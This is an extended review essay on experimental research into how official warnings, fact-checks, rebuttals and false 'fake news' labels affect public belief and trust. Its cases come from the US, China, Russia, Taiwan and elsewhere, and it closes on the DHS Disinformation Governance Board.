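Both camps moved in the same direction in Taiwan, but Tomz and Weeks (2020) found in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* that American reactions to foreign interference split along party lines. In spring 2018 they asked 2,948 US adults to imagine the 2024 presidential election. Some read that China, Turkey or Pakistan had stayed out of it. Others read that the country had endorsed a candidate, with or without a threat of consequences if the candidate lost, or that it had given money, spread true or false information, or hacked voting machines. The candidate the country favoured won in every scenario.

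In *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (2019), Tomz and Weeks report that 5% of participants disapproved of a foreign country's behaviour when it stayed out of the election. An endorsement raised disapproval by 35 points and a threat by 52. Spreading lies raised it by 81 points, and spreading true but damaging information raised it by 75. Participants objected mainly to a foreign country taking part, and cared little whether it told the truth. Labelling information as coming from a hostile source may therefore provoke much the same reaction whether the information is true or false.

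Disapproval depended on which candidate benefited. Among Democrats, it rose by 53 points when the foreign country endorsed a Republican and by 26 when it endorsed a Democrat. Republicans showed a similar double standard. The effect on trust depended even more on who benefited. Democrats' trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points when endorsements or threats favoured the Republican, but hardly changed when the same acts favoured the Democrat.

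It is reasonable for people to lose some trust in an election result if a foreign country has hacked the voting machines. But an endorsement doesn't alter any ballots, so a fall in trust this large suggests that many participants reacted more to the help their opponents had received than to any evidence of a miscount.

The scenario presented the interference as fact, so these participants had no reason to doubt it. More people would disbelieve a real announcement, and officials could say that the campaign had changed few votes, so the loss of trust might be smaller. The experiment does show that a warning can damage trust among people who fully believe it. Participants lost trust in elections and democracy, mostly when their own candidate had lost. An agency could therefore keep its reputation for accuracy and still lead many of the losing candidate's supporters to doubt a sound election.

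Bauer and Wilson suggest that Americans can treat interference as a partisan issue because it rarely threatens their country's independence, while Taiwanese voters cannot. But in the two experiments, the Americans learned who had won with foreign help, while the Taiwanese read an official denial of a rumour, so the contrast may be due as much to the texts as to the countries.

### Alleged foreign backing of protests

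Governments facing protests often blame foreigners. In 2019 Ecuador's president, Lenín Moreno, attributed protests over fuel subsidies to Venezuelan agitators. In Belgium that year, a minister said intelligence services had told her that foreign powers were directing the youth climate protests, but the services denied it.

Chow and Levin (2025), in *Muddying the Waters*, surveyed 2,563 Americans in 2020 and 2,664 Canadians in 2021 to test the effects of alleging foreign interference in a protest. Participants read about an imaginary protest in 2025 by 5,000 people who feared that an oil pipeline would contaminate a community's water. Some then read that there had been no foreign interference, while others read that their country's intelligence agencies were either 75% or 100% certain that Russia, Saudi Arabia or Norway had secretly given the protesters money or training.

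The allegation of foreign help increased support for arresting and restraining the protesters by about 8 percentage points in the United States and 11 in Canada. It reduced support for the government giving in to their demands by about 6 points in each country. The effects did not clearly depend on which country was accused of helping, whether it gave money or training, or whether the help began before or after the protests. Protests led by Black or Indigenous rights groups lost no more support than those led by environmental groups.

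Chow and Levin estimate that doubts about the protesters' sincerity accounted for 18% of the lost support for concessions among Americans and 15% among Canadians, so most of the loss had other causes. One Canadian participant wrote that concerns from a genuine protest would deserve checking, but that protesters financed by the Saudi government should go home. However, the protesters' funding would not change the danger to the water supply.

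In a further, unplanned analysis, Chow and Levin found that the allegation increased support for arrests most among people who cared most about the environment. They think these people felt betrayed by a group that had seemed to share their cause. It may also be that people who cared little about the environment already favoured arrests, which would leave less room for their support to rise. The allegation lowered participants' opinion of the people making the argument but did not change their general views on pipelines and fracking.

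Outside experiments, people sometimes reject official allegations of foreign influence. During the 2019 Moscow election protests, Russian officials accused the US embassy, the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle and Google of stirring up the demonstrators. *Most Russians Don't Believe Western Meddling Is to Blame for Moscow Protests* (The Moscow Times, 2024) reports a poll by the independent Levada Center in which most respondents did not accept this, and 32% dismissed the claims as an attempt to smear the protesters. Russia already kept a register of "foreign agents", so the accusation was familiar. In China, the authorities spread stories of foreign influence after protests against the zero-COVID policy in 2022. *China's foreign interference narrative fails to demonize the nationwide anti-zero-COVID protests* (Global Voices, 2022) reports that the tactic did not work, although similar stories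 had earlier roused patriots against foreign journalists.

In the Russian and Chinese cases, the government was defending itself against the protesters it accused, and the public could see other reasons for the protests. Chinese citizens who had lived through lockdowns could explain their neighbours' anger without a foreign plot. Chow and Levin's participants knew only what was in the scenario, which included no reply from the protesters. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a credible allegation that goes unanswered. The Russian and Chinese cases suggest that it is hard to make such an allegation credible, but the evidence comes from a poll and a news report, neither of which has a control group, so the allegations may still have turned some people against the protesters.

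### Whether to publicise minor campaigns

Some specialists in influence operations argue that officials and researchers do harm when they exaggerate foreign campaigns. Publicity can spread a false story to people who would otherwise never have seen it, and it encourages the belief that politicians and fellow citizens are foreign puppets. Operators may also benefit from exposure. The Russian front that spread the yacht story went on publishing even though the US government had already sanctioned it. Investigators have a motive to overstate a campaign's effect, because a dramatic discovery can win them press coverage and funding.

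The experiment by Tomz and Weeks gives this argument some support, since people lost faith in democracy even when the interference was an endorsement. But Tomz and Weeks did not compare publicising a small campaign with keeping quiet about it, which is the choice officials face.

The argument against official silence is that it leaves people uninformed about material that can affect them. Nassetta and Gross found that an unlabelled RT video made Democrats less likely to believe that Russia had interfered in the 2016 election. Silence can also look like concealment if people later learn that an agency knew about a campaign, especially if the agency has issued a false denial before. If officials say nothing, voters may first hear about the campaign from a party that wants to use it against its opponents.

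How far a campaign has spread should therefore affect whether officials make a public statement about it. Suppose a forged video has persuaded 4,000 people, and a statement would correct 1,000 of them. If 5 million people hear the statement and one in a thousand wrongly concludes from it that foreigners control the election, the statement creates 5,000 new mistaken beliefs. If the video had persuaded 400,000 people, a statement that corrected the same share would correct 100,000 and still create only 5,000 mistaken beliefs. These numbers are invented, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is the hardest to estimate, but officials who know only that a campaign exists can't make the comparison at all.

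Officials can also say a video is false without saying who made it, as Bucks County did a day before the federal agencies named Russia. Naming Russia was less urgent than the correction, so the agencies could have taken more time to estimate how many people had seen the video and how many of those sharing it were ordinary Americans. Given those figures, a voter who had shared it in good faith would have had less reason to think the government was calling him a Russian agent.

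## When the official label is wrong or self-serving

Nearly all the warnings in the experiments so far were correct. But officials also call true information false, sometimes by mistake and sometimes to protect themselves. In late 2019 Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist in Wuhan, warned colleagues of a possible outbreak resembling SARS, a deadly respiratory disease. Officials reprimanded him for spreading rumours, and he signed a police document stating that his comments "were not factual and broke the law", according to Big Think's *Study*. He had died of COVID-19 by early February 2020, and the government later declared him a martyr.

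The Chinese word for rumour, *yaoyan*, covers unconfirmed information as well as falsehoods, so officials can apply it to a true report before it is confirmed. If the report is later confirmed, people who took "rumour" to mean "false" will conclude that the officials were mistaken or lying. Fang (2022) examines how the Chinese government co-opted the fact-checking format for propaganda during the pandemic.

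### What rebuttals in China achieve

A government can persuade people that a rumour is false without regaining the trust it lost. Huang (2017), in *A War of (Mis)Information*, reports two experiments from 2012 with about 1,400 Chinese internet users. Some read two rumours, some also read a rebuttal of one or both, and a control group read no rumours or rebuttals. The rumours lowered trust in the government and support for the regime, even though they offered little evidence. Rebuttals generally reduced belief in the rumours but often failed to restore trust. They worked better when the government produced solid, vivid evidence or when a public figure whom people saw as independent endorsed the rebuttal.

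The rumours caused this loss of trust, so it isn't a trust cost of the rebuttals. It may have persisted because readers who accepted that one story about officials was false were still thinking of similar stories they believed. Nearly four in five participants were in their twenties, compared with three in ten Chinese internet users at the time, so older people may have reacted differently.

A rebuttal can also serve a government without persuading many people. *Wedging and Chilling* compares what people posted just before and just after an official rebuttal during an incident of online activism in China. People, especially dissenters, shared less information afterwards, but their beliefs changed little. According to the study, this happened because the rebuttal divided the dissenters and made the official view look dominant. If censors also began deleting posts at that time, the deletions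 would account for part of the drop. A survey of beliefs alone would have made the rebuttal look like a failure, although it gave the government much of what it wanted.

### A denial that proves false

In February 2012 Wang Lijun, the vice mayor of a Chinese city, fled to a US consulate, and state security officers later took him away. The city government said he was receiving "vacation-style treatment" for his health, and the phrase instantly became an internet joke. *When “Fake News” Becomes Real* (Wang and Huang, 2021) cites this case and Li's, and tests how such a discovery affects people's trust.

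In a study of participants in China, one group read a rumour about the government's policy on registering cars. A second group read the rumour and an official denial. A third learned that the government had denied the rumour and that the rumour later turned out to be true.

At first, people who read the denial believed the rumour less than people who had read only the rumour. Learning that the rumour was true raised belief in it and lowered belief in the denial. It also left people slightly less satisfied with how the government handled car registration than those who had seen the denial go unchallenged.

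Three weeks later, Wang and Huang showed another rumour and its official denial to the people who had learned that the first denial was false, and to new participants. According to Big Think, the first group was much less likely than the second to believe the new denial, and was also less satisfied with the government. This effect lasted unusually long, since the effect of a single political message, such as an attack advertisement, often disappears within days. Wang and Huang think the experience is memorable because people in authoritarian countries rarely see an official denial proved false. Their explanation matches the earlier calculation, in which an exposed error did the most damage to an agency with a near-perfect reputation.

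The follow-up compared returning participants with new ones, so the groups differed in more than whether they knew the first denial was false. The returning participants had chosen to come back, and the earlier survey had already made them think about rumours and denials. A better control group would have been returning participants who saw the first denial but never learned it was false. The new denial also resembled the old one, so the result doesn't show whether people would doubt the government on unrelated subjects.

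The fall in satisfaction is harder to interpret than the fall in belief. People who learned that the rumour was true found out both that the government had misled them and that the policy was real. If they disliked the policy, that alone could have made them less satisfied. Researchers could separate the two reactions by telling another group about the policy without any denial beforehand.

### Official claims that help even after a correction

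Wang and Huang compared an exposed denial with an unexposed one. A government deciding whether to lie would also want to know how it would fare if it said nothing. Xiang and Neo made that comparison in *Political Fact-checking and Its Effects on Public Attitudes*, testing 2,186 people in China in June 2021, but with flattering statistics instead of denials.

Some participants read only neutral background on the economy or on air pollution. Others also read an official claim, for example that fine-particle pollution in Beijing had averaged 85.9 micrograms per cubic metre in 2014, 4% less than the year before. The rest read the claim and then a correction. The air pollution correction came from researchers at Peking University, who put the average at 98.57 micrograms.

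| Difference on a 100-point scale | Economy | Air pollution |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the government: official claim vs background only | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Support for the government: corrected claim vs background only | +4.1 | +7.0 |
| Favourable view of the economy or air quality: corrected claim vs background only | +5.4 | +5.0 |
| Belief that official figures are truthful: corrected vs uncorrected claim | −4.3 | −4.0 |

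The corrections made people doubt official figures. They also lowered support for the government by 2.6 points on each topic, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Support was still higher than among people who had read no official claim. On these numbers, the government gained from the claim even though readers learned within minutes that experts disputed it.

The gain was less certain among people outside the Communist Party. Non-members who read the correction on the economy expressed 3.7 points more support than those who read only the background, a difference that could be due to chance. On air pollution, the difference was still 6 points. Xiang and Neo suggest that some participants may have expressed more support than they felt because they feared the consequences or took the official claim as a cue to follow the party line. They also excluded people who failed comprehension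 checks, which could have made the groups less comparable because they had read different material.

The two Chinese experiments are compatible. In both, people trusted official information less after learning that some of it was wrong, and Xiang and Neo found that the initial gain in support exceeded the loss. But people probably forgive an optimistic statistic more easily than a denial of something true. Xiang and Neo also questioned people immediately, so they could not test whether doubt about official figures would weaken the government's next announcement.

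One official's statements can also make another part of the government less persuasive. In early April 2020, Rafkin, Shreekumar and Vautrey showed 1,900 Americans the CDC's latest projection of coronavirus deaths. They reminded a randomly chosen group that President Trump had earlier played down the threat. People who saw the reminder were less likely to revise their own estimates after reading the projection, and they reported less trust in the government.

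### Imitation fact-checks in Russia

Russia's government and its allies have copied the look of independent fact-checking. In 2017, the state broadcaster RT opened a section rebutting criticism of Russia, and similar pro-government sites multiplied during the pandemic. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, television programmes and a network called War on Fakes used the same format to dismiss reports of war crimes.

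Researchers tested such imitations on 2,949 people in Russia in September and October 2023. Participants read a news story from an invented channel on the messaging app Telegram, either about a Russian missile attack in Ukraine or about inflation in Russia. Some stories favoured the government, for instance by blaming Ukrainian air defences for the destruction, and others blamed the government. Some participants then read a second post that called the story fake, with images and links as support. These posts imitated War on Fakes when they attacked anti-government stories and an independent Russian fact-checker when they attacked pro-government ones.

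Debunks made the stories less credible whichever side used them. Stories scored about 2.5 out of 4 on average, and a debunk lowered the score by about 0.25 points. The pro-government debunk about the missile attack had the largest effect, at 0.47 points, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 for the other three. The researchers think it appealed to national pride. But they tested only one story for each side of each topic, so that story may have been easier to discredit.

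Critics of President Putin found pro-government debunks less credible than anti-government ones, while his supporters found them more credible. The debunks had no measurable effect on general trust in traditional or online media.

The debunks also did not change how much people blamed Russia, Ukraine or the West for the war. They did make people more likely to agree that the conflict is too complicated to identify a culprit, by 0.15 points on a scale from −2 to 2. This change appeared only among critics of the government, at 0.36 points among people critical of Putin and 0.27 among those who distrusted television. Debunks from both sides seem to have contributed, although neither side's effect was clear on its own. An opposition fact-checker can discredit a piece of propaganda and still leave some of the government's critics less willing to say who is responsible for the war.

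The researchers suggest that contradictory claims give critics an excuse to avoid a judgement that could be dangerous or painful. Alternatively, critics may have chosen "too complicated" as the safest answer in a survey. If so, anti-government posts, which were riskier to agree with, should have led to more evasion than pro-government ones, but they didn't. The experiment wasn't designed to identify the cause, so the researchers' explanation remains tentative.

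None of these debunks carried the government's name. People who read a debunk from the European Commission could allow for its self-interest, but readers of an imitation fact-check may mistake one side of a dispute for an independent source. The same text might have been less convincing under the Russian defence ministry's name. Participants were also not told before answering that any debunk was misleading, so the experiment could measure the benefit of a false label to its source but not the damage once people learn the label is false.

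### Politicians who call true stories fake

Politicians in democracies also dismiss accurate reports as fake, usually in their own names. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. Because people know that forgeries and false stories exist, a guilty politician can plausibly claim to be the victim of one. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured this benefit in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022.

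Participants read about or watched a real incident in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The study used four politicians, two from each party, none of whom was still in office or running for it. Some participants then saw an invented response attributed to the politician. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another accused political opponents of being behind the story. A comparison group saw no response.

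After written reports, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either claim. The attack on opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and by 0.17 in the other party, where people on average still rejected the politician, but no longer strongly.

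Lying about a video was much less effective. Only one of four tests found a clear gain, when politicians blamed their opponents just after the 2022 midterms. People may find video harder to dismiss, but the lies also differed. A politician facing a written report only had to deny the story, while one facing a video had to claim that somebody had used AI to make a realistic forgery, known as a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues note that AI tools for making false video have become much more accessible since they ran the experiments, so real footage may now give less protection against such lies.

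Politicians gained support in all three earlier experiments, even though these found no clear change in whether people believed them. Some participants may have admired the politician for fighting back, or welcomed an excuse to keep supporting someone they liked. The last experiment used a more specific question about belief. In it, 44% of people who saw no response thought the politician "really said" the offensive words, compared with 35% or 36% of those who saw a claim of misinformation.

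Calling a report "fake" may add little to an ordinary denial. In one experiment, claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but its small advantage over a simple denial could have been due to chance. Trust in the media was lower after either kind of denial than after an apology, but claims of misinformation did not measurably reduce it compared with no response. The apology may therefore have raised trust by confirming that the report was accurate.

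Politicians can directly harm a news outlet by accusing it of spreading disinformation. *Populist attitudes and politicians’ disinformation accusations* (2022) reports an experiment with 1,330 people in which such accusations lowered trust in the outlet and made its report seem less accurate, while trust in the politician hardly changed. Only people with strong populist attitudes also lost trust in the media in general. Using the phrase "fake news" made no difference.

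The study warns that politicians could use the same tactic against scientists and health authorities. A health agency can therefore lose trust because a politician has labelled its accurate warning as disinformation. Surveys that find distrust of an agency can't show by themselves whether the agency's own errors or other people's accusations caused it.

### Immediate gains and delayed costs

A politician who calls a true story false gains support immediately and loses it only if the truth becomes known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false denial raises support by 6 points and that exposure would later lower it by 15. If the chance of exposure is 20%, the expected loss is 3 points, so the politician still comes out ahead on average. Once the chance of exposure passes 40%, the expected loss exceeds the gain. This calculation leaves out the people the lie harms.

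The evidence for the gain is stronger than for the loss. Schiff and colleagues found a gain in repeated experiments with written reports, but they questioned people immediately after the lie. Wang and Huang measured the loss three weeks after exposure, but only for one policy in one country. Nobody can tell from these separate experiments how the gain and loss would balance over several years of denials.

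The chance that a false label will be exposed depends partly on its subject. Car owners eventually find out whether the registration rules have changed, and an epidemic that officials deny will reach people's own families, but few Russians can check who destroyed a building in Ukraine. A dishonest government thus has most to gain from false labels on subjects that its citizens can't check. Even on subjects they can check, false labels may work for a while. The Russian participants knew what they paid in shops, yet on average debunks about inflation were not clearly less effective than debunks about the war.

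Independent journalists and fact-checkers also make exposure more likely. Where they are weak, officials get away with more false denials, but if Wang and Huang are right about why people remember exposure, each one that is exposed does more damage to trust. That damage may come too late to deter anyone, because the official who issued the denial may have left office by then. Successors who tell the truth will then face a public that no longer believes them.

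An honest agency that wrongly flags a report can suffer the same loss of trust, since people who already suspect it of concealment will see the mistake as a lie. It can reduce this risk by not calling a report false when it is merely unconfirmed. When Li warned of a disease like SARS, officials in Wuhan could have said that doctors were still investigating, which would have remained accurate whatever the doctors found.

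## Effects on true information and on trust in general

Officials in Wuhan cast doubt on a true report when they called Li Wenliang's warning a rumour. A warning about one claim, or about misinformation in general, can also make people doubt true information that nobody has labelled.

### Wrongful flags and missing labels

Wrongly warning people about accurate information makes it less believable. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. Carey and colleagues used the same name for the wider doubt that their Zika message seemed to cause in Brazil. Freeze and colleagues (2021) tested the effect with political news. Correct warnings helped people discard false details, but only a little. Mistaken warnings made accurate news less credible and led people to discard true details.

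A labeller's mistakes can do the most harm to the people who trust it most. Suppose the flagged claim in the earlier example with three readers was true. The reader who thought the agency was careful moved from a 40% to an 84% chance that the claim was false, so her squared error rose from 0.16 to 0.71. The reader who suspected concealment moved to 21%, so his fell to 0.04. A wrongful flag can mislead an agency's supporters without reducing their trust in it if they never discover the mistake.

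An unlabelled item can instead gain credibility through the implied truth effect described earlier. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false headlines and left others unlabelled. People rated the unlabelled headlines as more accurate than did a control group that saw no warnings. In a second experiment, about which headlines people would share, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which let participants guess that an unmarked headline was unchecked.

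True headlines can benefit from the same inference, so labeling particular items doesn't necessarily make people doubt everything else. A general warning about misinformation gives readers no such reason to trust unlabeled headlines.

### Six approaches in three places

Between August and October 2022, researchers compared six responses to misinformation in the United States (2,008 participants), Poland (2,147) and Hong Kong (1,972). All participants except a control group saw two posts on a mock Facebook site. Some read fact-checks, which stressed either who had made a false claim or whether the claim was correct. Others read tips for spotting misinformation or tips for spotting biased reporting. The rest read news coverage of the misinformation problem, with or without the context that misinformation is not widespread. Everyone then used a four-point scale to rate the accuracy of three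 true claims and two false ones that the researchers had made up.

| Change in belief compared with the control group | False claims, US | True claims, US | False claims, Poland | True claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | No clear change |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | No clear change | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | −0.14 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
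| Tips for spotting bias | No clear change | −0.10 | No clear change | −0.16 |
| News coverage without context | −0.14 | −0.13 | No clear change | −0.13 |
| News coverage with context | −0.27 | −0.13 | No clear change | −0.14 |

In the United States, only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment. In Poland, nothing clearly improved it, and news coverage without context made it worse. The Hong Kong results were similar in direction but could all be due to chance. The Hong Kong sample was much younger than the other two, and the researchers suggest its members may have had more practice with corrections.

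The Polish figures may contain a coding or reporting error. The researchers report that belief in false claims in Poland averaged 1.26 with a standard deviation of 1.11, a combination that is impossible on a scale from 1 to 4.

Whether the American fact-checks did more good than harm depends on how much of what people read next is true. If the changes in the table's first row applied equally to every item in a news feed, the total loss of belief in true items would exceed the loss in false ones once more than about 77% of the items were true. For news coverage without context, the threshold would be 53%. The researchers cite evidence that most people rarely encounter misinformation, so the share of true items in real feeds is probably well above both thresholds. But participants rated the claims immediately after reading the posts. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week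 later, all the effects had gone, so the benefit and harm of a single exposure both seem to be brief.

The researchers also asked about trust in seven institutions, including journalists, scientists, the government and fact-checkers. Most of the approaches had no detectable effect on trust, either overall or in any one institution. This is evidence against a large loss of trust in fact-checkers. It is compatible with the penalty for debunking that Stein and Meyersohn found, since a reader can think worse of one journalist without losing trust in journalists as a group. Participants also saw only two posts, which may be too few to change a long-held opinion of an institution.

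The researchers designed one version in each pair to avoid side effects. For instance, they expected that stressing the claim would cause less distrust than blaming whoever made it. In almost every comparison, however, the revised version did no better than the usual one. The revisions may have been too subtle to notice, since more than a third of participants couldn't correctly identify what they had read, but the results were similar among those who could.

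### General warnings and accurate news

In *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) studied what happens when a warning, unlike a fact-check, doesn't tell readers which claim to doubt. They had 1,305 Americans read one of five texts. The first was a false article, which either denied that humans cause climate change or claimed that elites use the media to control the public. The second was the same article followed by a fact-check. The other three were a warning that misinformation is everywhere, a message that misinformation is dangerous but fairly rare, and an unrelated story about restoring a painting.

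Participants then rated the credibility of four accurate headlines from 0 to 100. Those who had read the warning gave lower ratings than those who had read about the painting. The uncorrected false article also lowered ratings, but the same article with a fact-check had no clear effect. Since all the headlines were true, the experiment didn't test whether the warning would also help people reject false ones.

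Van der Meer and colleagues explain the result with truth-default theory, which holds that people assume messages are honest until something makes them suspicious. A warning that misinformation is everywhere could trigger that suspicion.

The result also makes sense in Bayesian terms. A fact-check is evidence about one claim, whereas the general warning is evidence about how many claims are false, so a reader who accepts the warning should doubt every headline more. The extra doubt improves her calibration only if she had underestimated how much of what she reads is false. Participants rated the accurate headlines 56 out of 100 on average, which suggests that many were already too doubtful.

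Politicians and other prominent people may do similar damage when they talk about fake news. Van der Meer and colleagues cite an experiment by Van Duyn and Collier (2019) in which people exposed to such talk trusted the media less and identified real news less accurately.

Not every experiment has found this spillover. In *The (Un)Intended Consequences of Emphasizing the Threats of Mis- and Disinformation*, Hameleers (2023) tested a warning combined with tips for spotting false news. The 377 participants, from the United States and the Netherlands, each read one article on immigration, either accurate or false. In the two countries combined, the warning did not clearly change the credibility of either article. Among Americans, it lowered the credibility of the accurate article by about half a point on a seven-point scale and left that of the false one almost unchanged. The American result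 could easily change in a larger study because it comes from only 188 people spread over four groups, and Hameleers describes the evidence as limited and preliminary.

The effect may depend on how much people trust the media. In *Striking the balance between fake and real*, Hameleers and van der Meer (2026) showed Americans a general warning about misinformation, a warning about misinformation on the war in Ukraine, or a version of either warning that also stressed how much news is trustworthy. A control group read about a painting. All 1,105 participants then judged eight true and eight false statements. In the tests they had planned in advance, the researchers found no effect on belief in true or false statements.

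An unplanned analysis suggested that the general warning had opposite effects on people with low and high trust in the media. The researchers scored belief in the true statements from −8 (calling them all false) to 8 (calling them all true). They estimated that the warning lowered the score by about 0.7 points for a person whose trust in the media was one standard deviation below average, and raised it by about 0.4 points for a person one standard deviation above. In one passage of their discussion, they write that the warning made people who trust the media more suspicious, but by their own estimates it increased those people's belief in the true statements.

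If the pattern is real, a general warning makes people who already distrust the media doubt accurate news even more. The warning about Ukraine seemed safer because, among people with low trust, it reduced belief in false statements and had no clear effect on belief in true ones. Both results need a new experiment designed to test them, since Hameleers and van der Meer looked for them only after their main tests had found nothing.

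### The dispute over prebunking games

Some prebunks try to teach people what manipulation looks like, which should help them more than a warning alone. In Bad News, a free online game that more than a million people have played, players pose as spreaders of misinformation and win followers by using six techniques, such as impersonation, conspiracy theories and trolling. In the first evaluation of the game, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019) found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing than before. The researchers took this as early evidence that the game worked.

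A player who had simply become more suspicious of all headlines would give the same answers. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) therefore reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, to separate discernment from response bias. When the true and false items were comparable, the games did not improve discernment. Players had become more inclined to call any item false.

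The size of this shift varied between the experiments in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham. In one with 198 people, players' discernment rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which could be chance, while their response bias rose by 0.47. In another with 118 people, response bias rose by 1.40 standard deviations among players but also by 0.55 in the control group, so some of the added scepticism may come from rating the same headlines twice.

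Some experiments on the list showed better discernment. In those published in 2024, the gains were at most 0.19 standard deviations. The 2023 reanalysis found better discernment in only two cases. One was the 2019 evaluation, with about 14,000 players, but its true headlines had received so much news coverage that players already rated them close to the maximum before the game. Players might have kept believing such familiar facts even if the game had made them much more suspicious in general. The other, by Iyengar and colleagues (2023), tested 1,002 people from Indian universities and found a gain of 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone in that study rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier to sort.

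Seabrooke and colleagues tried to settle this by giving the same headlines to 150 Indian participants and reversing the order of the sets for half of them. They found no significant change in discernment or response bias. The area under the ROC curve was 73% before the game and 72% after. Their study was large enough to detect a gain like the one in the earlier Indian experiment, but could have missed a much smaller gain. Each set contained only two true headlines, so one unusual headline could strongly affect the result.

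Researchers who support prebunking, including van der Linden, have replied with the analysis of 33 experiments mentioned earlier. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reports that both games and videos improved discernment without increasing response bias.

The sample is impressive, but Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group and could share a flaw. For instance, if their false items contained obvious signs of manipulation that real misinformation often lacks, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging news. More experiments of the same kind would not correct this.

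Other researchers have found less favourable results. Four teams repeated an earlier test of the game Bad News, using more true tweets than the original. All four found that the game reduced belief in false tweets, but also reduced belief in true ones by the same or nearly the same amount. Another group combined individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false.

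Research groups disagree, so it is unclear whether the games improve discernment, and any gain is probably small. The games may also increase general suspicion. Independent teams have found this effect, but Simchon and colleagues did not.

One possible improvement is to let players practise on real headlines. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that told people whether their answers were right. Discernment improved, mainly because people became better at recognising real news. But in the experiment that compared Bad News with and without the exercises, the gain with them was only 0.06 standard deviations, which Seabrooke and colleagues consider negligible.

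### Alarm about disinformation

General warnings can also affect what people think of democracy and how much they would let governments restrict speech. *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2024) tested this on 1,790 Americans in May 2022. One group read an alarming article about disinformation that cited real academic studies. Another read an article that cited the same studies but added evidence that disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects. A control group read nothing.

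The control group rated made-up news as a serious problem, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. The alarming article raised this rating by 0.17 points, while the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The alarming article probably had less effect because most people were already so worried that their ratings couldn't rise much.

The alarming article also increased support for restricting speech online by 0.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.38) and reduced satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points. Both effects were barely statistically significant. The balanced article had neither effect. The alarming article had no clear effect on four other outcomes, including acceptance of election results and support for democracy as a system of government. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to accumulate as people see such warnings repeatedly, but they tested only one alarming article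 and surveyed people right after they read it.

Someone who learns of a real danger may reasonably support restrictions despite the harm to free expression, which the survey questions mentioned. The concern is that people may support them because a warning has exaggerated the danger.

Political loyalties could make such warnings more divisive. In the control group, Republicans rated the threat of disinformation lower than other participants did (5.2 points compared with 5.7). They were also more likely to say that politicians who represent people like them are often falsely attacked for spreading it. A Republican who believes this may see an official campaign against disinformation as an attack on their own side, even if it names no party.

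A balanced account can therefore reduce fear, but there is little evidence that it protects belief in accurate news. In the three-place experiment, news coverage lowered Americans' belief in true claims by about 0.13 points whether or not it explained that misinformation is not widespread. The researchers suggest a specific figure might have worked better than a general reassurance. However, Van der Meer and colleagues cite a study by Lyons, Merola and Reifler (2020) in which statistics on how much misinformation people consume made misinformation seem more common and influential.

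## What happened when governments labelled information in practice

Many Americans distrusted the US Department of Homeland Security's Disinformation Governance Board before it had labelled any claims. The department announced the board in late April 2022 to guide its work on false information that foreign governments, criminal organisations and people smugglers spread on purpose. Critics, including Republicans and civil liberties advocates, feared that the board would interfere with Americans' speech. Some called it a "Ministry of Truth", after the propaganda ministry in George Orwell's *1984*. About three weeks after the announcement, the department paused the board, and its director, Nina Jankowicz, resigned. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Disinformation Governance Board (2023)*, the department scrapped the board after an advisory council saw no need for it.

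Dinan (2022) reported a TIPP Insights poll of people who were following the story closely. Of these, 55% did not trust the department to decide what counts as disinformation, including 32% who had "no trust at all", while 42% did trust it. The pollsters had no answers to the same question from before the announcement, so the poll can't show whether the board lowered trust in the department or only revealed existing distrust. People who follow a controversy closely may also hold stronger opinions than everyone else.

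### Was the launch at fault, or the idea?

The board's defenders said people had misunderstood it. Alejandro Mayorkas, then secretary of homeland security, told senators that the department had worked on disinformation for nearly ten years and had wanted the board to write rules that would keep this work from infringing free speech. If so, people rejected something the department had never proposed. But Dinan points out that the department never made the board's job particularly clear, which left politicians free to guess at its motives.

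Hardtke (2025), in *Bad Idea Poorly Executed*, agrees that the public relations were poor but thinks the more basic problem is that Americans have no generally accepted definition of disinformation. Without one, official judgements about it look subjective and raise fears of partisanship. Hardtke also argues that treating disinformation as a threat to the homeland makes people more anxious and therefore easier to manipulate. The paper's summary advises the government to drop the word "disinformation" and concentrate on giving people timely, accurate information.

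The argument can't be settled from the record, because nobody launched a second board with a clearer purpose and a duller name. The election experiment by Carey and colleagues is a rough comparison. About six months after the department paused the board, explanations from CISA, an agency in the same department, made Republicans more likely to accept Biden's victory. This fits Hardtke's advice, since the material mostly explained how officials protect ballots. However, participants may not have known that CISA belonged to the department behind the board.

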